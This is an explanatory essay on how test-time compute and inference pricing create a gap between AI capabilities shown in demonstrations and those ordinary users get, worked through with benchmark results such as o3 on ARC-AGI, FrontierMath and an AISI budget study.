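# Inference cost as a gap between demonstrated and deployed AI capabilities

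## What test-time compute is and who pays for it

Test-time compute is the computing an AI model does while working on a task. Most leading models can use more or less of it on the same question, and they usually do better with more. A model's best results can therefore cost far more than its ordinary users pay, which leaves a gap between what the most advanced systems have done in demonstrations and what people get from them day to day.

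OpenAI tested its o1 model on the 2024 papers of the AIME, a fifteen-question mathematics exam for the strongest high school students in the United States. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 problems (74%) when it tried each one once. Taking the most common answer from 64 tries per problem raised the average to 12.5. With 1,000 tries per problem, ranked by a trained scoring function, the average reached 13.9 (93%). The model and the questions stayed the same, but raising the score from 74% to 93% took roughly a thousand times as much computing.

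### Tokens, training and inference

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of a word, and providers usually bill by the token. OpenAI charges separate rates for input tokens (what the customer sends), cached input tokens (text its system has already processed and can reuse at a discount) and output tokens. The reasoning that a model writes before its answer counts as output, even when the user sees only a summary.

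The setting a user chooses can make a large difference to the bill. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who tries the same drawing request on new models, ran it on Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at two settings. At "high" the model used 5,311 output tokens and cost 3.99 cents. At "xhigh" it used 31,477 tokens, about as many words as a short novella, and cost about 23 cents.

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. To train the model, the developer first adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, using a very large body of data. The developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over everyone who later uses the model. A hypothetical $1 billion training run costs $10 per user with 100 million users and $5 per user with 200 million. The inference cost of each task does not fall as users are added. If one user's task costs $6 in computing, the next user's task costs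 another $6, a point the research group Epoch AI makes in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

For some years this hardly mattered to users. Noam Brown, in his 2026 lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, puts the cost of a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under a cent, at a time when training costs were growing rapidly. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), examines what changes when developers put their extra computing into inference instead. One change is that a user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on everything else, whereas a larger training run makes the model more expensive for every purpose. Another is that richer users can buy better answers. When Ord wrote, OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference.

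Ord also roughly estimated that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, so 100 times more inference is worth about 25 times more pre-training. The estimate draws on studies from 2021 and 2023, before reasoning models, and Ord warned against relying on it too heavily because the benefit varies widely between tasks.

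### Ways to spend more on one task

The most direct way to use more test-time compute is to let the model reason for longer. The model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to generate them in sequence, which takes time. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Dmitry Rybin (2026) calculates that ten minutes of reasoning at a typical 50 tokens a second produces 30,000 tokens. Providers now offer reasoning length as a setting. The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model released in September 2026, lists five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max.

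A model can also work for longer by using tools. It can search the web, run a program, read the error message and try again. This requires a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Scaffolds matter a good deal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests of reasoning, reports two results on a test in which the model must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, the model scored 62.7% for $26,000. With a different scaffold, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. The second result also used a lower effort setting (high rather than max), so extra effort cannot explain the better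 score.

Parallel test-time compute means making many attempts side by side. It need not take longer than a single attempt, but something then has to choose among the results. The choice can be made by majority vote, as with the 64 AIME answers, by a scoring function, or by a set of tests if the answer is a computer program. Another OpenAI experiment from 2024 shows how much this choice matters. OpenAI entered a version of o1, trained further for programming contests, in the International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. The model produced many candidate programs for each problem, and OpenAI's selection method picked 50 of them, for a total score of 213 points. Picking 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold, without a selection method.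 The contest's own grader did the selecting in that case, but most real tasks have no such grader.

According to Brown, parallel attempts are the faster of the two approaches but use computing less efficiently, and majority voting stops improving before 100 samples. Some methods mix the two. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study, tested a sequential method in which the model receives its own feedback on a wrong answer and tries again. It also found that using more tokens does not always improve accuracy.

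The newest way to use more test-time compute is to run a team of agents. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, and a lead agent can divide a job among other agents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes a model that can run engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents. The time systems spend on one problem has grown accordingly. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, while today's scaffolds run for days or weeks.

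These methods multiply each other's costs. Rybin prices one 60,000-token stretch of reasoning at $1.80, then supposes ten copies in parallel, ten rounds of writing and checking, and ten suggested lines of attack. Counting two model runs for each round, the total is $1.80 × 10 × 20 × 10, or $3,600. (Rybin's note gives $360, which looks like a slip in the multiplication.)

### Why long reasoning began to pay

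Asking a model to think step by step was already a known technique in 2022, and so was voting, which means sampling many answers and taking the most common one. Brown gives the example of Minerva, a Google model whose score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with voting. But a model trained only to imitate text has had little practice at long reasoning. It may make an early error and build on it, which wastes the extra tokens.

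Reinforcement learning changed this. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, has it attempt each one several times, and adjusts its weights to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model trained this way, sampled 16 answers to every question. Brown's slides show that its accuracy and the length of its answers rose together during training. Training rewarded correct answers, and longer reasoning turned out to be a way to get them. OpenAI says o1 similarly learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and switch approaches when the current one was failing.

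Epoch AI, following Ord, argues that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs productively. A developer can pay for the training once, but users must pay for the long outputs each time they want the benefit.

### The o1 chart of September 2024

OpenAI announced o1 with a chart that many later arguments start from. Its two panels plotted accuracy on the AIME, one against the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other against test-time compute. In both, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

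On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts: 10, 20, 30. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples: 1, 10, 100. On Ord's reading of the test-time panel, which Epoch AI repeats, 100 times more compute took o1 from around 20% to around 80%. Suppose that the 20% cost $1 (OpenAI left the numbers off the axis, so the dollars are made up). If the line is straight, then

accuracy ≈ 20 + 30 × log₁₀(dollars spent)

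and $10 buys 50%, and $100 buys 80%. The first 30 points cost an extra $9 and the next 30 cost an extra $90. Doubling the spending adds about 9 points wherever one starts. The line obviously has to bend at some stage, since another tenfold increase would put accuracy at 110%.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord remarked that the panels look like healthy, steady progress until one checks the axis and sees how fast the costs are climbing. ARC Prize drew the same conclusion at the time, that accuracy rose linearly while compute rose exponentially. In its own testing, o1 took 70 hours over 400 puzzles that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning, finished in 30 minutes. The chart is now dated, and it covered only one model on one exam. Newer measurements over many more tasks show more variation in how performance rises with spending.

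### Price per token, cost per task and the provider's cost

What a customer pays for a task depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used, so a model with more expensive tokens can still cost less per task. I Like Kill Nerds (2026), a programming blog, compared two OpenAI models using figures from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models. GPT-5.6 Sol at its max setting scored 51 on the firm's index and cost $1.25 per task. The newer GPT-6 Astra at its medium setting scored 52 and cost $1.16. Astra cost less because it needed fewer tokens, even though OpenAI lists its output tokens at $50 per million and Sol's at $20.

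Equal token prices can hide a difference as well. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both had a list price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found them level on its index, with Astra at about 40% of Fable's cost per task. And within a single model the effort setting moves the cost while the token price stays put. On Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page the average task cost $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at max, for index scores of 43 and 57. (The firm revises its index, so these figures do not line up with the blog's, and only comparisons within one edition mean much.)

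The token price varies with how quickly the customer wants the work. Here are the prices for GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI's *Flagship models* page, with the output cost of Rybin's ten-minute, 30,000-token stretch of reasoning added in the last column.

| GPT-6.2 Astra | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 30,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background work, done within 8 hours | $4.80 | $24 | $0.72 |
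| Standard | $8 | $40 | $1.20 |
| Ultrafast, to the end of February 2027 | $24 | $120 | $3.60 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $48 | $240 | $7.20 |

The same number of tokens from the same model costs five times as much with the fastest option as with the slowest, at the same level of effort.

These figures are all prices, not what OpenAI spends on chips, electricity and buildings to produce the tokens. Providers generally don't publish those costs. Fast service probably costs more to run, but the doubling of the Ultrafast price in March is a commercial decision, and OpenAI also sold GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional price until the end of November 2026. A fall in price may mean that inference has become cheaper to provide, or only that the provider has accepted a thinner margin.

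Subscriptions further weaken the link between how much computing users consume and how much they pay. Willison had GPT-6 Astra produce an illustration that would have cost $4.24 at the token prices OpenAI charges developers. The existing subscription covered it at no extra charge, though OpenAI still had to supply the computing.

Estimates of what a famous result cost depend on the price per token used. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a nearly 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then reran its models on the problem with varying amounts of test-time compute to see how often they succeeded. It did not give a cost for the original proof, but Rybin estimated one from the 120-page summary of the model's reasoning. If the full text was 20 times longer, it ran to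 2,400 pages, or at most one to two million tokens. That would cost at most $100 at $50 per million tokens, or $540 at the $270 per million that Rybin gives for GPT-5.5 Pro. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the estimate excludes any failed runs.

### Time horizon and elicitation

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50% time horizon of four hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours. The model itself may finish such a task in ten minutes. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best possible performance in a test, for example by improving the prompt or the scaffold, or by allowing more attempts.

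Both depend on the budget, the most that may be spent on one attempt. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, says it usually chooses a fixed level of spending and reports each agent's score at that level. This is adequate if scores level off early, but less useful if they are still rising. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly complains that single figures in general, including the length of task an agent can finish, don't show how much compute the agent had before the testers stopped it.

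## What separates a demonstrated capability from a deployed one

A capability curve plots a model's success rate against the budget for each attempt. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows rough versions of these curves. It plots systems by score and cost per task, and a line joins each model's results at different reasoning levels.

- Demonstrated capability is what an operator has shown a system to do, at whatever budget the operator chose to spend.
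- Purchasable capability is what the system does at the largest budget an outside customer can buy.
- Deployed capability is what the system does at the budgets at which people widely use it.

A developer can usually spend more on running its own model than its products allow customers to spend, and most customers don't choose the most expensive setting. But a rich customer with a good scaffold may outspend the developer's own demonstration.

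The cost gap is how much of the difference between demonstrated and deployed capability comes from the price of test-time compute. It can be expressed as lost performance or as a multiple of price.

### The gap in points and the gap in price

Take an invented model that solves 20% of a set of tasks when it has $1 to spend on each, and gains 15 percentage points with every tenfold rise in spending:

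success rate (%) = 20 + 15 × log₁₀(dollars per task)

| Budget per task | Success rate | Who spends this much |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | Users with easy tasks |
| $10 | 35% | Ordinary users, at most (deployed) |
| $100 | 50% | Customers on the most expensive setting (purchasable) |
| $1,000 | 65% | The developer, in a demonstration (demonstrated) |

The developer got 65% by spending $1,000, while ordinary users spending $10 get 35%, a gap of 30 percentage points. The price would have to fall by a factor of 100 for those users to get the developer's result for $10.

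The gap in points better measures how far today's users fall short of a headline result, while the gap in price is more useful for estimating how long they will wait for it. If the price of a given result fell tenfold every year, a 100-fold gap would close in two years.

A large gap in price can mean a small or a large gap in score, depending on how steeply the score rises with inference cost. If the demonstration cost a hundred times too much to deploy and the model gained only 3 points per tenfold rise in cost, users would be 6 points behind the demonstration. At 30 points per tenfold rise, the slope in Ord's reading of the o1 chart, they would be 60 points behind.

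Both measures can overstate the gap. The price gap should be measured to the smallest budget that reaches the demonstrated score, which may be less than the operator spent. If the invented curve had gone flat at $200, the last $800 would have added nothing to the score, and the price gap would be a factor of 20. The score gap should account for users switching models. If a smaller model solves 45% of the tasks for $10, sensible users will choose it, and the score gap shrinks to 20 points.

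Falling prices close the gap to a particular past demonstration, but not necessarily to the newest one. After a hundredfold fall, the users in the example can match the old demonstration's 65% for $10. But the developer can still spend $1,000 a task, which now buys what $100,000 used to buy, or 95% if the line stays straight. Users would then still be 30 points behind the newest demonstration.

### Other causes of delay

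Many things besides the price of computing can keep a demonstrated capability from users. If a customer could pay the full $1,000 for one of the invented tasks and get the 65% chance of success, then cost was the only obstacle.

A developer may decline to sell access to a model, even to customers willing to pay, because it considers the model too dangerous to release or is still testing it. Until the developer releases it, the public is limited to models already on sale, even if prices fall a hundredfold.

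Chip shortages are harder to classify because they don't always raise prices. A provider short of chips can ration its service with waiting lists and usage limits, so some customers can't buy what they need even if they have the money. Or it can raise its price until demand fits the supply, which makes the shortage part of the cost gap even though each token costs no more to produce. Outsiders often can't tell a scarcity price from a wide profit margin.

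If the customer lacks the scaffold instead, they pay $1,000 and score less than 65%, because the demonstration used software they don't have. The effect can be large, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. OpenAI reports that the same change of scaffold raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the test's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

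ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings with both a standard scaffold and a better one. With the better scaffold, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting, and its most expensive run cost $23,457, less than the cheapest run with the standard scaffold ($26,098). Changing the scaffold produced a high score for less money, but a user who saw only the standard results might well have concluded that a high score needed a bigger budget.

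Slow adoption can also delay deployment, even when customers could buy the capability. A company may have to connect the model to its records, retrain staff, satisfy its lawyers and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Cheaper tokens make it easier to experiment, but the company still has to do this work.

Several of these causes can operate at once, so removing one may only reveal another. Any shortfall that would remain if test-time compute were free is not part of the cost gap.

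### o3 on ARC-AGI

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. GPT-4o had reached 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results at two compute levels chosen by OpenAI. With 6 samples (attempts) per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish. With 1,024 samples and roughly 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%. The larger run took 13.8 minutes per puzzle, compared with 1.3 minutes for the smaller one, so many of the extra samples must have run in parallel.

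The cost of this is hard to determine because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. ARC Prize estimated it by counting the tokens and multiplying by another model's price, and has changed which price it uses twice.

Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figures, which included a price of $6,677 for the 6-sample run on a separate set of 400 public puzzles but no price for the 1,024-sample run. The run on the public puzzles used 111 million tokens, which implies $60 per million. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, this raised the estimate for the 1,024-sample run from around $3,000 per puzzle to possibly $30,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the price of a later model,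 o3-pro, which was $80 per million tokens.

The table applies each price to the token counts for the 100 unpublished puzzles, about 335,000 tokens per puzzle in the smaller run and 57 million in the larger. The $60 and $600 figures are inferred from ARC Prize's published totals.

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Per puzzle, 6 samples | Per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
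| March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The last row is the current estimate, which ARC Prize's table rounds down from $27 to $26. One entry on ARC Prize's page seems not to have been updated in the last revision, because it still lists the 6-sample run on the public set at the March 2025 price of $167 per puzzle. At $80 per million tokens, that run costs about $22 per puzzle.

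So the dollar figures changed by a factor of ten while the run stayed the same. The cost ratio between the two configurations is about 170 in every row because it comes from the token counts. That ratio is therefore much more reliable for comparing budgets within one model than any single dollar figure quoted for o3.

Between these two configurations the gap is huge in price and modest in points. A factor of about 170 bought 11.8 points, or about a dozen more puzzles out of 100. At the current estimate the larger run cost $453,000 more in total, which is about $38,000 for each additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. Even the cheaper configuration was too expensive for ordinary use, although it did fit within the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard. (At the March 2025 price it would have cost about $20,000 and missed the limit.)

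Most of the difference between GPT-4o's 5% and o3's 87.5% came from a new kind of model, which the public did not yet have, rather than from greater spending on inference. ARC Prize wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

The public still could not buy the o3 preview when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and did not offer the preview's level of test-time compute. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles but did not train the released model on them directly. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard.

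ARC Prize later listed the released o3 at 60.8% for $0.50 per puzzle and o3-pro at 59.3% for $4.16, both at high effort. o3-pro cost about eight times as much but scored no higher, so the best a customer could get from either product was about 61%, compared with the 87.5% OpenAI had demonstrated.

Of that 27-point shortfall, 11.8 points were clearly due to cost, since only the spending changed between the preview's two configurations. The other 15 points, from 75.7% down to 60.8%, had mixed causes, because the released model used far less compute per puzzle but was also a different model with different training. ARC Prize's results don't show how much each difference contributed, and a customer could not have recovered all 15 points by choosing a higher setting.

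Within a year, new models reached the demonstrated scores at much lower prices. The forum comment *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 75% for $0.49 per puzzle. That is about a 54th of o3's $27 for nearly the same score, and a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people. The comment also lists Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that uses more test-time compute, at exactly 87.5% for "presumably" $44. If that is right, the price of the higher score had fallen about a hundredfold. The $44 figure is weak, though, because the comment describes the true cost as unknown, and ARC Prize's leaderboard has a note about provisional estimates based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices.

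Today's price is probably lower still. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to November 2026, lists two models from August 2026 that match o3's 87.5%: Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and xAI's Grok 4.6. Many models now share the top score of 98.5%. Even the smaller models that developers sell as cheap options have scored higher than o3, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 89.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 98.5%. The page doesn't list prices, so an exact update to the $4,560 figure can't be worked out from it.

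Models with the same score on one benchmark can also differ in capability. Qwen3.8-27B and Grok 4.6 tie on ARC-AGI-1, but they score 42.4% and 67.1% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-1's puzzles have been public for years, and newer models may have seen many of them or their imitations in training, which probably makes the fall in price look somewhat larger than it was. I doubt familiarity explains most of the fall, since ARC Prize expected the o3 preview to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute, and both models beat that.

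### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The proof, which has passed a computer check, shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026).

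That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed the cost, which can't be calculated from the hours alone. As a very rough estimate, if every agent wrote without pause at 50 tokens a second, which Rybin calls a typical speed, they would have produced about 158 billion tokens in total. At GPT-6 Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, that would cost about $8 million.

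The real figure could be several times higher or lower. Agents spend time waiting for programs to finish, which would reduce the total. Counting input tokens, which the estimate leaves out, would raise it, because agents read a lot of text, including each other's work. The estimate also uses OpenAI's list prices, which OpenAI itself does not pay.

Even knowing the exact cost would not be enough to measure the cost gap, because we can't tell from one success on one problem how often the same effort would succeed, or whether 1,000 agents would have been enough. OpenAI's reruns on the Erdős unit-distance problem began to answer such questions. A similar experiment here would be expensive, but without one we don't know how the success rate changes with the amount of compute used.

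The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started with a promising human idea, the computing bill would understate what it takes to solve such a problem without one.

A proof also differs from o3's puzzle scores in that, once one organisation has paid for it, any mathematician can read it and build on it for free. Finding another proof of that difficulty still costs as much as before. A single proof can therefore matter a good deal to the world while the capability that produced it is still far too expensive for wide use.

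### Physics calculations for under $3

Impressive results can be inexpensive. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model reached the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several of the model's answers were initially marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions.

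The 50 calculations cost less than $150 in total, or under $3 each on average. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, $3 buys at most 60,000 output tokens, which take about 20 minutes to generate at 50 tokens a second. OpenAI sells the model to the public, so a physicist can run similar calculations for about what the researchers paid. For anyone willing to spend $3 on a problem, cost creates practically no gap between the demonstrated capability and the deployed one.

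These were well-defined calculations with definite answers, and the result does not show that the model can choose a good research question or settle a famous open problem for the same money. But many physicists spend days on such calculations, and if they are not yet using a model for them, the price of test-time compute is unlikely to be the reason.

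## How performance rises with spending

The simplest model of a capability curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis:

score = a + b × log₁₀(budget)

The constant a is the score at a budget of one unit, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The slope b is the number of points the model gains each time its budget grows tenfold. Changing the unit changes a (switching from dollars to cents lowers it by 2b) but not b, so b is the measure of how much extra spending helps.

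For the invented model that solves 20% of its tasks at $1 each, a is 20 and b is 15. Each additional point requires multiplying the budget by 10^(1/15), or about 1.17. The next point therefore costs about 17 cents more per task at a budget of $1 per task, $17 more at $100, and $1,700 more at $10,000. The cost of a large improvement depends heavily on the slope, b. Gaining 30 points requires 10 times the budget if b is 30, 100 times if b is 15, and 10 billion times if b is 3.

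This line predicts scores above 100% beyond about $215,000 per task and negative scores below about 5 cents, both of which are impossible. A real curve therefore starts flat, rises, and flattens again, and the logarithmic model describes only the middle. The curve often flattens well below 100%, because the AI model can't do some tasks at any affordable budget.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of 19 open models, found that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of compute and then levelled off. The plateau came early on school mathematics and much later on competition problems. OpenAI's o1 chart had shown only the rising part.

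Returns diminish in a similar way for agents that work for a long time. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and every system kept improving throughout that range. It measured quality in Elo points, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Making independent attempts and keeping the best one gains exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because a side that makes ten times as many attempts as its opponent is ten times as likely to produce the best one. Agents can beat that rate for a while by building on their earlier work, but their gains per tenfold increase eventually fell below it.

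### Repeated attempts

The arithmetic of independent attempts helps explain why so many curves look logarithmic. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that 25 attempts all fail is 0.95^25, or 28%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 72%. Fourteen attempts are enough to raise the chance of at least one success above 50%.

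A benchmark score, however, is an average over many tasks, so a score of 5% is ambiguous. The model might have a 5% chance of solving each task, or it might always solve 5% of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case making 25 attempts at each task would still solve only 5% of them. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the tasks fall into five equal groups with success rates of 20%, 4%, 0.8%, 0.16% and 0.032%. All three cases average 5% on a single attempt.

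| Attempts per task | Every task has a 5% chance | 5% of tasks always succeed, the rest never | Chances spread from 20% to 0.032% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 18% |
| 25 | 72% | 5% | 37% |
| 125 | over 99% | 5% | 57% |
| 625 | over 99% | 5% | 76% |

The first two cases are the extremes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting the average into the formula gives an upper bound when tasks differ in difficulty. So a model that averages 5% on a benchmark could solve anywhere from 5% to 72% of the tasks within 25 independent attempts, and the average alone isn't enough to predict the result.

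The score in the last column rises by 13 points with the first fivefold increase and by about 20 with each one after that, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. With each increase, the model solves the rest of one group of tasks and begins to solve the next. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the general pattern. On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over a benchmark can still improve slowly if enough tasks have a success rate close to zero, because those tasks stay unsolved long after the model has solved the others.

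*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, found that models from the same family needed roughly the same multiple of attempts to get from one level of success to another. In Bay and Yearick's mathematical explanation of this pattern, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), where a small α means many tasks are very hard. If α is 0.3, each halving of the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts as the last.

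On real benchmarks, gains can slow sooner than that. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) tested GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, 32 times on 290 difficult mathematics problems. A single run solved 29%. The share solved at least once was 39% after four runs, 45% after 16 and 46% after all 32. If every problem had the same 29% chance of being solved in each run, 32 runs would have solved practically all of them. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points and going from 16 to 32 added 1.5, whereas a logarithmic curve would have risen by the same amount with each doubling. Epoch AI guessed that the total would level off below 50%.

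To check, it ran GPT-5 100 more times on each of ten problems the model had never solved, and every attempt failed. A problem with a 1% chance of being solved on each attempt would be solved at least once in 132 attempts in total about 73% of the time, so it is very unlikely that all ten problems had a 1% chance. But problems with a 0.01% chance would nearly always look impossible after that many attempts.

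Errors in the benchmark may also explain some of GPT-5's apparent plateau. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version that, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In the results, a problem with a wrong answer key looks the same as one the model can't solve, however much anyone spends on it.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) has no answer key because it consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. In the official run, each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none.

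Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, mostly on larger budgets and with varying setups. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports these results for all attempts, including the official ones:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
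| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | |

Fourteen of the 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every problem had had a 7% chance of being solved on each attempt, the attempts would have solved about 13 different problems on average. They solved five, and two of those accounted for ten of the 14 successes. This is much closer to a model always solving a few tasks and never solving the rest, although most problems had only two to five attempts, too few to reveal a small chance of success.

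Failed attempts also account for most of the cost. Finding the five solutions took over $220,000 of computing across all attempts, or more than $44,000 per problem solved, though no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. A user who knew in advance which problems the model could solve would have paid a tiny fraction of the total.

By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. So an AI system could solve some of the problems that GPT-6 Astra had repeatedly failed to solve in Epoch AI's setup.

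### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from AISI, is the most thorough comparison of budgets, covering up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment ran each of six models ten times on every task in five benchmarks. The six were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Stronger models have since replaced all of them. Data for the other two benchmarks came from earlier cybersecurity tests on a different but overlapping set of models.

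The caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per run, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so long runs needed context compaction. Whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part.

Models could also submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, the software invited the model to refine its answer or try something different. In half the runs, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it learned whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned. These runs ended at the first fully correct submission. A separate model stopped any run in which three or more consecutive submissions amounted to the same answer.

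The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the usual published level, or above the top of the range where published budgets vary. The last column shows the slope b, which is the gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Cap, tokens | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
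| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its usual budget was already close to the cap, so that gain came from just 37% more tokens. Per tenfold increase in tokens, its score rose nearly as steeply as FrontierMath's. HealthBench gained almost nothing from more than 600 times its usual budget.

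McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each curve was still rising at the cap. They measured the gain over the last doubling of the budget, converted it to points per tenfold increase, and counted anything below 1 point as a plateau. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models on the larger of the two cybersecurity tests at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. A newer result also suggests room for improvement on command-line tasks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.6 mode that runs several agents at once raised the model's Terminal-Bench score from 88.8% to 91.9%, at a higher cost.

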